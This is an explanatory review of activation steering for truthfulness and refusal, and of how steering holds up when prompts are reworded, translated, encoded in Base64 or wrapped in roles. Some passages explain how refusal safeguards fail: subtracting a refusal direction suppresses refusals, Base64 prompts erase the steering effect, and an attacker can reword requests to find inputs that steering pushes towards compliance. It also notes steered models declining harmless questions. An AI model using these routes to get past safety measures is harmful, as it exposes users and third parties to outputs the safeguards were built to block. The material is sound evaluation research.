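# How well activation steering for truthfulness and refusal holds up when the input changes

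## What activation steering does and what it means for it to be robust

Activation steering changes how a language model behaves while it runs, without retraining it. A developer finds a direction in the model's internal numbers that is associated with some behaviour, such as answering truthfully or declining a harmful request, then pushes those numbers along that direction every time the model produces a word. The method can require little data and computing time. Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, needed only a few hundred labelled examples to make a model more truthful on a standard test, and Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, computed a steering vector in less than five minutes on one graphics processor. Steering requires access to the model's internals, so most research uses models with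 publicly downloadable weights, such as Llama, Qwen and Gemma.

Developers find the direction using one set of prompts, typically short English questions in a fixed format. Users write in other languages, make typos, wrap the question in a role-play, or deliberately try to get around the safeguard. Steering is robust to the extent that it still has its intended effect on these inputs. Researchers measure robustness in several ways, which can lead to opposite conclusions about the same experiment.

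### The operation

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. It then passes the vectors through a stack of layers. A token's activation at a given layer is the vector the model has computed for it there. Each layer contains attention heads, which bring in information from other tokens, and a small network that processes the result. The layer adds its output to the vector it received, and this running sum is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the sum into a probability for every possible next token.

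Because each layer only adds to the stream, a developer can add something too, and later layers will process it like any other contribution. The basic operation is

h′ = h + α·v

where h is the activation at the chosen layer, v is the steering vector, α is the steering strength and h′ is what the next layer receives. Only h depends on the prompt. The developer picks the vector, the layer and the strength in advance.

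All three choices matter. Panickssery and colleagues tried every layer of Llama 2 7B Chat and found the largest effects at layer 13 and nearby layers. They also found that large strengths degrade the text, which limits the usable range. Strengths can't be compared across methods because the vectors differ in length. In *FaithSteer-BENCH*, for example, Ding, Hu and colleagues (2026) used α = 1 for one method and α = 20 for three others on most of their models. They chose these values on held-out data and kept them fixed for every later test. This matches real use, where nobody can tune the strength for prompts they haven't seen.

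A developer can also remove a direction by subtracting the part of h that lies along v. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) describes how adding the refusal direction makes a model decline even harmless requests, while removing it suppresses refusal of harmful ones.

### Four ways of finding the vector

All four methods start from contrasting examples. The developer records the model's activations on "positive" examples that show the target behaviour and "negative" ones that show its opposite.

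Difference-in-means steering averages the gap between them. For N pairs,

v = (1/N) · Σ (h⁺ − h⁻)

Panickssery and colleagues, who call the method contrastive activation addition (CAA), make two prompts from each two-choice question, one ending with the letter of the target answer and one with the letter of the other answer. They record the activation at the letter in each prompt, take the difference, and average the differences over many questions. Both prompts contain the same question, so the effect of its topic cancels. The effect of the letter itself averages out only if the target answer is A for some questions and B for others.

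Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which the activations vary most. *Adversarial Robustness of Activation Steering in Large Language Models* (Le and Le, 2026) tests a version that pools the positive and negative activations and uses the labels only to choose the vector's sign. This version can pick out the wrong feature. In an invented example, each activation has two numbers. The first tracks the topic and is either −10 or 10. The second tracks truth and is 2 for true answers and 0 for false ones. Each topic appears once with a true answer and once with a false one. The difference in means is (0, 2), which tracks only truth, but the first principal component is (1, 0), which tracks only topic, because topic varies more. Ding and colleagues instead apply PCA to the differences within pairs, which removes the topic each pair shares.

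A linear probe is a simple classifier that learns to tell positive activations from negative ones. It computes a weighted sum w·h + b and converts it into a probability, and the weights, scaled to length one, give the steering vector v = w/‖w‖. Later studies usually call this method inference-time intervention, or ITI. In the original version, Li and colleagues trained one probe for every attention head, ranked the heads by probe accuracy (the best reached 83.3%, where guessing gives 50%) and steered only the top heads. They compared steering these heads along the probe's weights with steering them along the difference in means. The difference in means scored 42.3% on their main measure, against 34.8% for the probe's weights and 30.5% without steering, and they used it in most of their other experiments. One plausible reason for its higher score is that the direction that best separates two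 groups need not be the direction from one group to the other. The original ITI is therefore mostly difference-in-means steering at selected heads, while Le and Le, and Ding and colleagues, use the name for steering whole layers along the probe's own direction. Results for one version may not apply to the other.

These three methods give every input the same push. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) calls this a naive assumption, since it treats each input as though it started on the unwanted side. Learned input-dependent steering lets the push vary. The example in Le and Le's comparison is ODESteer, which learns a function

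B(h) = log( p⁺(h) / p⁻(h) )

that is high where an activation looks like the positive examples and low where it looks like the negative ones. At run time the method moves the activation uphill on B in small steps and recomputes the slope after each step; Le and Le used ten. If B were a flat, tilted plane, the slope would be the same everywhere and the procedure would reduce to h + α·v. With a curved B, the direction depends on where the activation starts. This looks as if it should help with unusual inputs, and perhaps it does, but the method still learns B from a fixed set of examples. On an activation unlike any of them, the slope is an extrapolation.

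### Truthfulness and refusal as targets

The usual test of truthfulness is TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions in 38 categories that common misconceptions can lead people to answer falsely. In the multiple-choice form, as Li and colleagues ran it, the model earns a point when it gives the truthful answer a higher probability than the false ones. In the free-text form, the model writes an answer, and two fine-tuned versions of GPT-3 judge whether it is true and whether it is informative. The main score is the rate of true answers multiplied by the rate of informative ones, because "I have no comment" counts as truthful and a model that never answered anything could get a perfect score on truth alone.

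Steering does make models more evasive. Li and colleagues found that stronger steering produced more replies of "I have no comment". *IDEEA* (2026), which proposes a method that picks a direction for each input, found that both ITI and difference-in-means steering led models to refuse questions on TruthfulQA. One variant of its own method cut the refusal rate from 0.31 to 0.08 while maintaining or improving the truth rate. A higher truth rate alone may therefore mean only that the model is evading more questions.

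Two-option hallucination items are a cruder test, in which the model chooses between an answer that invents something and one that does not. The score is the probability the model gives to the target answer. In Panickssery and colleagues' set the target is the hallucination, so a higher score means a less truthful model. Ding and colleagues reuse these items but describe their score in one place as the probability of the correct answer and in another as the probability of the target behaviour. Readers therefore need to check which answer is the target before treating a higher score as an improvement. Other tests measure faithfulness by giving the model a passage and a question and scoring whether the answer keeps to the passage. A false answer can score well on these tests if it repeats an error in the passage.

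Researchers measure refusal in three main ways. Two-option items offer a refusal and a compliant answer, and the score is the probability of the refusal. A free-text refusal rate is the share of replies that decline the request. The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that produce the unwanted output, though definitions differ a good deal. Le and Le count an attack as successful when a reworded question lowers the probability of the target answer to 0.3 or less. Their questions concern traits such as conscientiousness, so a high rate in their study means that steering failed but involves no harmful output.

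These measures can disagree even for one vector on one model. Ding and colleagues found that difference-in-means steering raised Llama 2 7B Chat's two-option refusal score from 0.65 to 0.77. Panickssery and colleagues steered the same model at the same layer and strength and had GPT-4 rate its written replies for refusal on a ten-point scale. The average was 4.62 both with and without steering. Refusal may also be more than one thing. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) reports that a single direction is enough to control the refusals that safety training produces, but that such directions do not fully cover refusal in general contexts. So results on two-option items are weak evidence about what a model writes, and results on truthfulness are weak evidence about refusal, except that a model which declines more will often look more truthful.

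### Ways of changing the input

An input perturbation is a change to a prompt's form that ideally preserves its meaning. The studies use five main kinds, which differ in how well they do this.

Encoding rewrites the prompt in a scheme such as Base64, which represents any text as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. A model can recover the content only if it can decode the string. Ding and colleagues also add an instruction about how to read the question and how to answer, so their encoding test changes two things at once. Their translation test changes only the language. They translated the English questions into Chinese and kept the vector they had built from English.

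Role and template changes alter what surrounds the question. A role prompt tells the model, for instance, that it is taking part in an evaluation. A template change may be as slight as labelling the options 1 and 2 instead of A and B. Ding and colleagues include a further variant, the standpoint test, which gives the model a rule to follow while answering. Such a rule can bear on which answer is right, and a lower score is then partly obedience. (They also test vectors built from 5 to 15% of the usual data. That changes the vector and leaves the input as it was.)

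Small rewordings and typos come closest to what ordinary users do. Le and Le generated them with three existing programs: one swaps in synonyms, one mainly alters characters, and one inserts words that a second language model suggests. Each program searches for the version that hurts steering most while passing an automatic check that the text stays similar, so the results show something near the worst case rather than the effect of an average typo. The check is imperfect, since replacing one word can reverse a yes-or-no question while the sentence still scores as similar.

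Jailbreaks are prompts written to make a safety-trained model comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. They often combine the other kinds of input change, but differ from them because the writer can see an attempt fail and try again.

### Three questions about robustness

If a developer steers a model towards refusing harmful requests and then perturbs the prompts, they can test whether the model still refuses, whether the steering vector still has any effect, and whether steering has weakened some other safeguard. Papers often draw conclusions about all three from a single number.

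Whether the wanted behaviour persists depends on the steered score alone. Ding and colleagues summarise it as retention, the steered score on perturbed inputs divided by the steered score on clean inputs, where clean inputs have the same form as the prompts used to build and tune the vector. Whether the vector still contributes depends on the steering gain, which is the steered score minus the unsteered score on the same input. The two are linked by simple arithmetic:

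fall in steered score = fall in unsteered score + fall in steering gain

Retention reflects only the left-hand side. Take a two-option refusal test where the steered score falls from 0.77 to 0.51 under some perturbation and the unsteered score on clean inputs is 0.65. The table lists three invented values for the unsteered score under the same perturbation.

| Input | Steered | Unsteered | Steering gain | Retention |
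|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.77 | 0.65 | +0.12 | |
| Perturbed, unsteered model drops to guessing | 0.51 | 0.50 | +0.01 | 0.66 |
| Perturbed, unsteered model unaffected | 0.51 | 0.65 | −0.14 | 0.66 |
| Perturbed, unsteered model drops further | 0.51 | 0.39 | +0.12 | 0.66 |

If the unsteered model falls to 0.50, it performs at chance, probably because it can no longer interpret the prompt. The model's own decline accounts for 0.15 of the total fall of 0.26, and the lost gain from steering accounts for the other 0.11. The vector itself may be sound, and the remedy would be to decode or clean up the text before it reaches the model. If the unsteered model stays at 0.65, it can still interpret the request and would refuse more reliably without steering. The vector causes the entire fall, and the developer should switch it off for such inputs. If the unsteered model drops to 0.39, steering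 adds as much as before, but the steered model still performs no better than chance. Retention is 0.66 in all three cases.

The steered scores and the clean baseline in this example are real results from Ding and colleagues' test of difference-in-means steering on Llama 2 7B Chat under Base64. Their stress tables give no unsteered scores, so the data do not show which row applies, but a score so close to 0.50 suggests that the model may be guessing.

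Retention has a further weakness on two-option tests, where random guessing scores about 0.50. A method that scores 0.77 on clean prompts cannot fall much below 0.65 in retention unless the model chooses the wrong answer more often than chance, and this minimum is higher for methods that start with lower scores. On Gemma-7B, difference-in-means steering for refusal fell from 0.58 on clean prompts to 0.48 under Base64. That is worse than guessing, but the retention is 0.83, above the benchmark's pass mark of 0.80. Retention can also make steering look more robust than it is, because a role prompt that makes the model more cautious by itself will raise the steered score regardless of the vector's effect.

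Steering gain avoids these problems but needs an unsteered run on every perturbed input, and its average can still mislead. Le and Le compute the gain separately for each question, using the log-odds of the target answer. They call an input steerable when the gain is positive and anti-steerable otherwise, although in the stricter sense an input is anti-steerable only if the vector moves behaviour away from the target. An average gain of +0.12 could come from a small improvement on every input, or from a large improvement on most inputs and harm on the rest. The second case is much worse for a safeguard, particularly if an attacker can find out which inputs steering harms.

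Retention and gain on the target behaviour don't measure whether steering weakens another safeguard. For example, a truthfulness vector might overlap with the directions the model uses for refusal. The model could then become more truthful and keep that gain under every perturbation, while complying with more jailbreaks. To detect this, researchers have to run the same attacks on the model with steering on and off and compare the attack success rates. Steering towards refusal also needs a test for overrefusal, which is declining a harmless request because it looks harmful. A vector strong enough to make the model decline everything would have perfect retention and an attack success rate of zero, so only a test with harmless requests would reveal the problem.

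## Tests on clean prompts and across ordinary prompts

The early evidence for steering came from clean prompts. Two papers from 2023 are still the ones usually cited, one on inference-time intervention (ITI) for truthfulness and the other on difference-in-means steering for several behaviours, including refusal. Both mostly reported averages. Researchers who later looked at individual questions found that steering shifts the model's answers in the wrong direction on a sizeable minority of them.

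### ITI on TruthfulQA

Li and colleagues worked mainly with LLaMA-7B, a base model with 7 billion parameters, and with Alpaca and Vicuna, two versions of it that other groups had trained to follow instructions. They started from the finding that a probe on LLaMA-7B's activations separated true answers from false ones much more reliably than the model produced true answers, a difference they put at 40%. If the activations contain information that the model's answers don't reflect, shifting the activations might make the answers more truthful.

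The method adds α·σ·θ at each selected attention head, where θ is that head's truthful direction, σ is the standard deviation of its activations along θ, and α is the strength. Because α is measured in standard deviations, the same value can be used for heads whose activations vary by very different amounts. To choose α and the number of heads K, Li and colleagues found directions with 5% of the TruthfulQA questions and compared settings on another 5%, repeating this with five random seeds. The combined score (the true rate times the informative rate) rose and then fell as α increased. They chose K = 48 and α = 15.

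In a separate comparison, steering every head gave a combined score of 35.4%, compared with 42.3% for steering only the selected heads. Steering in a random direction added less than one point, so the improvement depends on the direction used.

The main results are below, in per cent. Dividing the combined score by the true rate gives the informative rate.

| Model | Combined | True | Informative | Multiple choice |
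|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 30.5 | 31.6 | 97 | 25.7 |
| LLaMA-7B with ITI | 43.5 | 49.1 | 89 | 25.9 |
| Alpaca | 32.5 | 32.7 | 99 | 27.8 |
| Alpaca with ITI | 65.1 | 66.6 | 98 | 31.9 |
| Vicuna | 51.5 | 55.6 | 93 | 33.3 |
| Vicuna with ITI | 74.0 | 88.6 | 84 | 38.9 |

People usually quote the result for Alpaca, whose score doubled with almost no loss of informativeness. Vicuna's true rate rose by 33 points, but its informative rate fell by about 9, and LLaMA-7B's fell by about 8. The multiple-choice results are less impressive. LLaMA-7B wrote many more true answers under steering but ranked the true answer first hardly more often than before, so some of the free-text gain may reflect more cautious answering. Its multiple-choice figure rose to 28.8% when half of the questions were available for finding directions. Li and colleagues also had people rate LLaMA-7B's answers without knowing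 which were steered. Compared with their ratings, the automatic judges slightly overestimated truthfulness and underestimated informativeness, but did not seem to favour the steered answers.

They then tested the directions and settings from TruthfulQA on three other question sets. Accuracy rose from 46.6% to 51.3% on Natural Questions (real Google queries), from 89.6% to 91.1% on TriviaQA (trivia questions), and from 35.7% to 40.2% on MMLU (a general-knowledge exam in 57 subjects). On the first two sets, the model compared a true answer with a plausible false one written by GPT-4. Guessing would score 50% on such pairs, so steering moved the model from slightly below chance to slightly above it on Natural Questions. These results are decent evidence that the directions are not specific to common misconceptions, but much weaker evidence that they make a model reliable about facts.

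### Later tests of truthfulness steering

TruthfulQA is still the standard test, though it has changed. *DISCO* (2025) describes a revision in which the test's original authors dropped outdated questions, leaving 791, and paired each question's best correct answer with a "best incorrect answer". They now recommend this two-option form over the old multiple choice. *Don't Lose Focus* (2026) uses it, while other recent papers keep the older format. The judges also vary. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) trains two new judges from a small GPT-4.1 model, and takes its training and test questions from a 10% subset of TruthfulQA. That leaves about 40 test questions, so one answer changes the score by more than two points.

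Newer models also gain from steering, but generally less than Alpaca did. *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (2026) reports that the combined score for Llama-3-8B rose by about 17%, with more than 96% of answers still informative. *LinEAS* (2025) reports gains of up to almost 5% on the multiple-choice measure that Li and colleagues used, with 1,024 training samples. With only 32 samples, Lin-AcT, the rival method in that comparison, left two Qwen models less truthful than without steering and ruined a small Gemma model's performance on MMLU. *REAL* (2025) lists seven Llama and Qwen models whose unsteered multiple-choice accuracy ranges from about 25% to 40%, so a gain is hard to interpret without its baseline.

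Two papers repeat the transfer test with newer methods. *Steering When Necessary* (2025) applies a classifier and vectors learned from TruthfulQA to Natural Questions and TriviaQA, where they outperform both the unsteered Llama 2 7B Chat and ITI. *TruthFlow* (2025), which computes a separate correction for each question, reports good transfer to the same two sets and to HaluEval, which pairs right answers with invented ones. Both results are consistent with the original finding, but each paper tested its own method and changed the topic of the questions while keeping them as plain questions.

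The choice of measure can also hide damage from steering. *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models* (2025) counts steering as successful in its TriviaQA test when a previously wrong answer becomes right. A vector that corrected ten answers and made ten others wrong would therefore score the same as one that corrected ten and made none wrong.

### Refusal and hallucination in Llama 2

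Panickssery and colleagues tested seven behaviours in the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2 Chat. For refusal and hallucination they had GPT-4 write the two-option questions. They built the vectors from 408 refusal questions and 1,000 hallucination questions, and tested each on 50 more. Some hallucination questions contain a false assumption that the model should reject, and others are valid questions with one invented answer. The results for the 7B model, with the vector subtracted or added at strength 1, were:

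| Measure | Subtracted | Unsteered | Added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal, two-option | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.89 |
| Refusal, written replies (0–10) | 4.60 | 4.62 | 4.62 |
| Hallucination, two-option | 0.39 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Hallucination, written replies (0–10) | 2.60 | 3.28 | 3.84 |

To make a model more truthful, a developer would subtract the hallucination vector. Doing so more than halved the two-option hallucination score and lowered the hallucination rating of written replies by about a fifth. Steering for refusal did not change the written replies, even though the probability of choosing the refusal was more than twice as high with the vector added as with it subtracted. Two-option results were similar for the 13B model, where adding the refusal vector raised refusal from 0.78 to 0.86 and subtracting the hallucination vector lowered hallucination from 0.54 to 0.42.

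The paper does show altered replies at double strength. For example, when asked about its favourite planet, the model names Earth with the refusal vector subtracted, but with the vector added it answers that it has no personal preferences. This is a small sign of overrefusal, since the question is harmless.

Two details make the results look somewhat better than they are. Panickssery and colleagues chose the layer by its effect on the same 50 questions they used for testing, which favours whichever layer happened to suit those questions. They also describe the effect on a two-option version of MMLU, their test of general ability, as insignificant, although subtracting the hallucination vector lowered the 13B model's score from 0.63 to 0.57. Guessing scores 0.50, so the model lost nearly half of its margin over chance. Adding the refusal vector lowered the score to 0.59.

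### Inputs that steering pushes the wrong way

Suppose a model answers ten two-option questions about harmful requests, and its log-odds of refusing are 0.4 on each, a probability of 0.60. A hypothetical steering vector, A, raises the log-odds by 0.6 on every question. A second, B, raises them by 1.4 on six questions and lowers them by 0.6 on the other four. B's average gain is also 0.6, since (6 × 1.4 − 4 × 0.6) / 10 = 0.6.

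| | Average gain in log-odds | Average probability of refusing | Questions where refusal is likelier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | | 0.60 | 10 of 10 |
| Vector A | +0.6 | 0.73 | 10 of 10 |
| Vector B | +0.6 | 0.69 | 6 of 10 |

With vector B, both averages improve and the model now prefers to comply with four requests that it would have refused if left alone.

In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) looked for this pattern in real data. They applied Panickssery and colleagues' recipe to Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat, using 40 sets of two-option questions. Most of the sets concern personality, beliefs and attitudes to being shut down or changed. One set is TruthfulQA, but none tests refusal of harmful requests.

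For each question, they recorded the logit difference at seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a straight line through the results. The logit difference is the model's raw score for the target answer minus its raw score for the other answer. They use the slope of this line to measure how well steering works on that question, and a question with a negative slope is anti-steerable. A positive slope does not always mean that adding the vector strengthens the behaviour, because the slope is also positive if subtracting the vector suppresses the behaviour and adding it does nothing.

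The slopes varied widely within every set. They tended to form one broad cluster in sets where steering worked well overall, and often two in sets where it worked poorly, sometimes with one below zero. In several sets, almost half the questions were anti-steerable. One reason may be that every input gets the same push, a limitation that *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) also points out.

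Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, measured the gain more directly. They compared the logit difference with and without steering at strength 1 on 36 sets, with 500 test questions each, again using Llama 2 7B Chat. Steering moved the logit difference in the wrong direction on about a third of the questions, ranging from 3% in the best set to 50% in the worst. This share counts small and large shifts equally, so it does not measure how many answers changed. Still, it suggests that a vector does not simply strengthen a behaviour on every question.

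### Bias towards answer letters

Part of the variation comes from the answer format. Tan and colleagues found that the slope often depended on whether the target answer was labelled A or B, and on whether it was Yes or No. The vectors generally worked better when the target was Yes, though the pattern differed between sets, and neither letter had a consistent advantage. These labels explained a large part of the variation between questions in some sets, but most of it remained unexplained in others.

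Suppose a vector adds 0.3 to the logit difference because it has captured the behaviour, and also adds 0.7 in favour of the word "Yes" whatever the question. The gain is 0.3 + 0.7 = 1.0 when the target answer is Yes and 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 when it is No. On a balanced test the average gain is 0.3, which is the true effect on the behaviour, but half of the inputs are anti-steerable. On a test where Yes is the target four times out of five, the average rises to 0.8 × 1.0 − 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.72, and most of that gain comes from the preference for "Yes". We would have reason to expect only the 0.3 to carry over to written replies with no options to choose from.

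Tan and colleagues found this bias even though they had balanced their training data, which should have prevented it. Correcting the model's usual preference for one letter would not help either, because that preference affects which answer the model favours before steering, while this bias affects how far steering moves the model. They suspect that there are other, unidentified biases of the same kind. Two-option results for truthfulness and refusal therefore need to be broken down by label before anyone relies on them.

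### Predicting which vectors will be unreliable

Braun and colleagues first tested whether better training prompts would help. They wrote the prompts in seven ways, with and without an instruction, worked examples and the answer letter already in place, and kept the test prompts the same. Every version raised the average and none was clearly best, but 29% to 43% of inputs moved the wrong way, depending on the version. The vectors often pointed in quite different directions, with cosine similarities from 0.07 to 0.86 (1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular). How well steering worked depended on the set of questions, and hence on the behaviour.

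Two properties of the training activations predicted how well a vector would work. One is directional agreement, the cosine similarity between each pair's activation difference and the average difference. For example, if two pairs have differences of (3, 1) and (3, −1), the average is (3, 0), and each difference has a cosine similarity of 0.95 with it. If the differences are (1, 3) and (1, −3), the average is (1, 0) and the similarity is only 0.32, so the resulting vector resembles neither difference.

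The other property is how well the positive and negative activations separate along the vector:

d′ = |μ⁺ − μ⁻| / √( ½(σ₊² + σ₋²) )

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of each group's positions along the line. If the means lie 2 apart and both standard deviations are 0.5, d′ is 4 and the groups barely overlap. If both standard deviations are 2, d′ is 1, and many negative examples already sit further along the line than many positive ones. Higher values of either measure went with larger gains and fewer anti-steerable inputs. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) extends this work and again finds that both predict reliability.

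A developer can calculate both measures from the training examples before steering anything, so they are a quick way to reject a bad vector. They are less useful as a guarantee that a vector will work, because the evidence from Braun and colleagues covers only one model and one steering method. The measures also rank whole sets of questions and don't identify which inputs a vector will reverse.

### Changing the instructions around the question

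Tan and colleagues also tested whether a vector still works when the prompt changes. They built vectors with a neutral system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives a model), then prefixed the user's question with a sentence that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. For TruthfulQA the sentences were "You always respond truthfully" and "You always respond untruthfully". In a harder version, they built the vector under a system prompt that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour and tested it with a user instruction that did the opposite.

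These sentences change what the prompt asks for, so they are not strictly input perturbations. The slope partly corrects for this because it compares different steering strengths under the same prompt, which leaves out the instruction's own effect on the answer. Vectors that worked well under the original prompt also tended to work well under the new ones, with a rank correlation of 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen. However, a rank correlation reflects only the order of the sets and would be perfect even if the new prompt had halved every slope. Steering was weaker on average after the change, especially in Qwen, and a few sets were far from the trend.

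To compare prompts fairly, Tan and colleagues divided a transferred vector's slope by the slope of a vector built under the new prompt itself. This ratio tended to be higher when the unsteered model behaved similarly under both prompts, but its correlation with the difference in behaviour was weak (−0.26 for Llama and −0.46 for Qwen). They consider this a problem because people often want to steer a model towards something it does not normally do. The sets also ranked similarly in the two models (a rank correlation of 0.77 on clean prompts), and an extra comparison that included Llama 3.1 70B found high correlations too. A behaviour that steers badly may therefore still steer badly in a larger model.

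Panickssery and colleagues earlier ran a similar test on the two behaviours covered here. They gave Llama 2 13B Chat system prompts that encouraged or discouraged each behaviour and measured the steering vector's effect under each prompt.

| System prompt | Refusal, unsteered | Refusal, vector added | Hallucination, unsteered | Hallucination, vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
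| For the behaviour | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| Against the behaviour | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.42 |

The refusal vector kept its full effect when the system prompt included an instruction never to refuse, which is encouraging for a safeguard. When the instruction was always to refuse, the vector made refusal slightly less likely. The hallucination vector's effect shrank from 0.12 to 0.05 under either prompt. Each figure is based on 50 questions, so differences of a few hundredths may be noise, but a developer clearly can't measure a vector's effect once and assume it will stay the same.

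### Steering compared with prompting

The results in the same table leave it unclear whether a developer should use steering or just write a better prompt. Telling the 13B model to refuse produced a score of 0.95, against 0.86 for the vector. On hallucination, where lower is better, the vector scored 0.42 and a prompt asking the model to be accurate scored 0.47. Li and colleagues made a similar comparison with LLaMA-7B. Putting example questions and answers from TruthfulQA into the prompt gave a combined score of 49.5%, ITI with the same share of the questions gave 43.5%, and using both gave 51.4%.

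Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) ran the comparison on a much larger scale in *AxBench*, with 500 concepts and the 2B and 9B versions of Gemma 2. The task was to work a concept such as the Golden Gate Bridge into replies to ordinary instructions. For the steering methods, they tried 14 strengths per concept, chose the best one on half of the instructions and scored it on the rest. For prompting, a language model wrote a prompt for each concept. A judge model gave every reply separate ratings of 0, 1 or 2 for presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction, and fluency. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a low rating on any one pulls it down, and a fluent reply that ignores the concept scores zero.

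Prompting averaged 0.894. The strongest steering method, which learns detection and steering together, reached 0.543, and difference-in-means steering averaged 0.239. Steering along a linear probe's direction, the version of ITI common in later studies, scored only 0.098, although the same probes were among the best methods for detecting whether a concept was present in a text. A direction that detects a property very well can therefore be nearly useless for changing it.

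The ranking of steering methods is not settled. Sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations into many features without needing labelled examples, scored 0.165 in *AxBench*. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) report in *Steering LLMs?* that sparse autoencoders come close to LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning, when their features are better selected and labelled. But LoRA averaged only 0.615 in *AxBench*, well below prompting.

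It is uncertain how far this applies to safety. Steering a model to mention a bridge changes its topic, whereas a chat model can already refuse and a vector only has to make it refuse more often. Together, the three comparisons suggest that prompting is the baseline steering should beat on clean inputs, and that comparing steering only with an unsteered model overstates its usefulness. They don't show whether prompting or steering holds up better when a user works against it.

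### Random failures and deliberate ones

All of these experiments used fixed sets of test questions, and nobody was trying to make the steering fail, so the share of anti-steerable inputs is the rate at which someone would encounter them by accident. An attacker, however, can keep rewording a request. The lowest share that Braun and colleagues found in any set was 3%. If each new wording had an independent 3% chance of being anti-steerable, the probability of finding at least one such wording in twenty attempts would be 1 − 0.97²⁰, or about 46%.

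The real chance of finding such an input could be lower, because different wordings of the same request probably succeed or fail together. It could also be much higher, because an attacker who sees the replies can refine the wording that came closest. Even with such an input, the attack may fail, because the model may still refuse after the vector has pushed it slightly towards complying. An average over a fixed set of questions cannot distinguish these cases, however large the set.

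## Fixed-setting tests with encoded, translated and reformatted prompts

In *FaithSteer-BENCH*, Ding and colleagues tune each steering method on clean prompts, then keep its settings fixed while they change the form of the questions. They find that steering still works reasonably well after most of the changes but fails completely on questions encoded in Base64, and conclude that it is brittle. At least some of the models probably couldn't read the Base64 questions, so that result needs closer examination.

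### One setting for every prompt

The benchmark covers six models, with full stress results for four: Llama 2 7B Chat, Llama 2 13B Chat, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-7B. Ding and colleagues compare difference-in-means steering, the probe version of ITI, PCA on paired differences, and a PCA variant that uses activations from deeper layers. The two-answer questions cover eight behaviours, including hallucination, refusal, short-sighted reward seeking and a survival instinct.

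For each model, they searched for a layer where steering worked well (layer 13 in the smaller Llama, 14 in the larger one, and 17 in Qwen and Gemma-7B). They then tested strengths on calibration data, from −2 to 2 for difference-in-means steering and from −2 to 24 for the other methods, and kept the one with the best overall score across behaviours. If neighbouring strengths scored about the same, they preferred one from a stable stretch of the curve over an isolated peak.

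The same strength is therefore used for all eight behaviours, which can be a poor compromise. In Llama 2 7B Chat, PCA at strength 20 scored lower than no steering on seven of the eight, even though the candidate strengths included zero. PCA's weak results may reflect bad calibration rather than a flaw in the method. Difference-in-means steering and ITI give more reliable evidence, and they are the only methods with results for all six stresses.

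Five of the six stress tests change the prompt by adding role text, adding a standpoint rule, relabelling the options, translating it into Chinese or encoding it in Base64. The role text says that an AI governance body is testing whether steering vectors work. The standpoint rule appears before and after the question. The sixth test rebuilds the vector from a fraction of the examples, averaging over three random samples.

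### The three gates

A method has to pass three tests, which the benchmark calls gates.

| Gate | Prompts | Requirements |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Control | Clean | Probability of the target answer at least 0.70; gain in that probability at least 0.15; gain in accuracy at least 0.05; variance at most 0.020 |
| 2. General ability | Clean | Average accuracy on four unrelated tests falls by no more than 0.02 |
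| 3. Robustness | Stressed | Retention at least 0.80 under the worst of the six stresses |

Eight refusal settings (four models with two methods each) went through every stress. Steering raised the refusal score in all eight, but none passed the first gate. The two Llama models started high, at 0.65 and 0.67, and rose only to 0.77 and 0.75, less than the required gain of 0.15. Difference-in-means steering raised Gemma-7B's score by 0.16, but from a base of only 0.42, so it missed the 0.70 minimum. No hallucination setting met all four requirements either. The closest, difference-in-means steering on Gemma-7B, reached 0.80 with a gain of 0.14.

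The variance requirement is the most informative of the four. Ding and colleagues define this variance in one place as the spread of the steering gain across questions and in another as the spread of right and wrong answers. Only the first definition fits their results, because the variance is zero in every unsteered row. For difference-in-means steering on Llama 2 7B Chat, the variance for refusal is 0.05, so the standard deviation is 0.22, and the average gain is 0.12. If the gains followed a normal distribution, steering would have moved about 30% of the questions in the wrong direction. Braun and colleagues measured about a third in the same model on other behaviours.

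In all four models, difference-in-means steering for refusal passes the second gate and ITI fails it. With ITI, Llama 2 7B Chat loses 0.11 on average, and its reading comprehension accuracy drops from 0.56 to 0.38. None of the three gates tests for jailbreaks or overrefusal.

### Changes in plain text

The table shows the average probability of the refusal answer. The first two columns use clean prompts, and all columns after the first use steered models.

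| Model and method | Unsteered | Steered | 10% of data | Role | Standpoint | 1/2 labels | Chinese | Base64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B, difference in means | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.51 |
| Llama 7B, ITI | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.51 |
| Llama 13B, difference in means | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.48 |
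| Llama 13B, ITI | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.49 |
| Qwen, difference in means | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Qwen, ITI | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.49 |
| Gemma, difference in means | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.48 |
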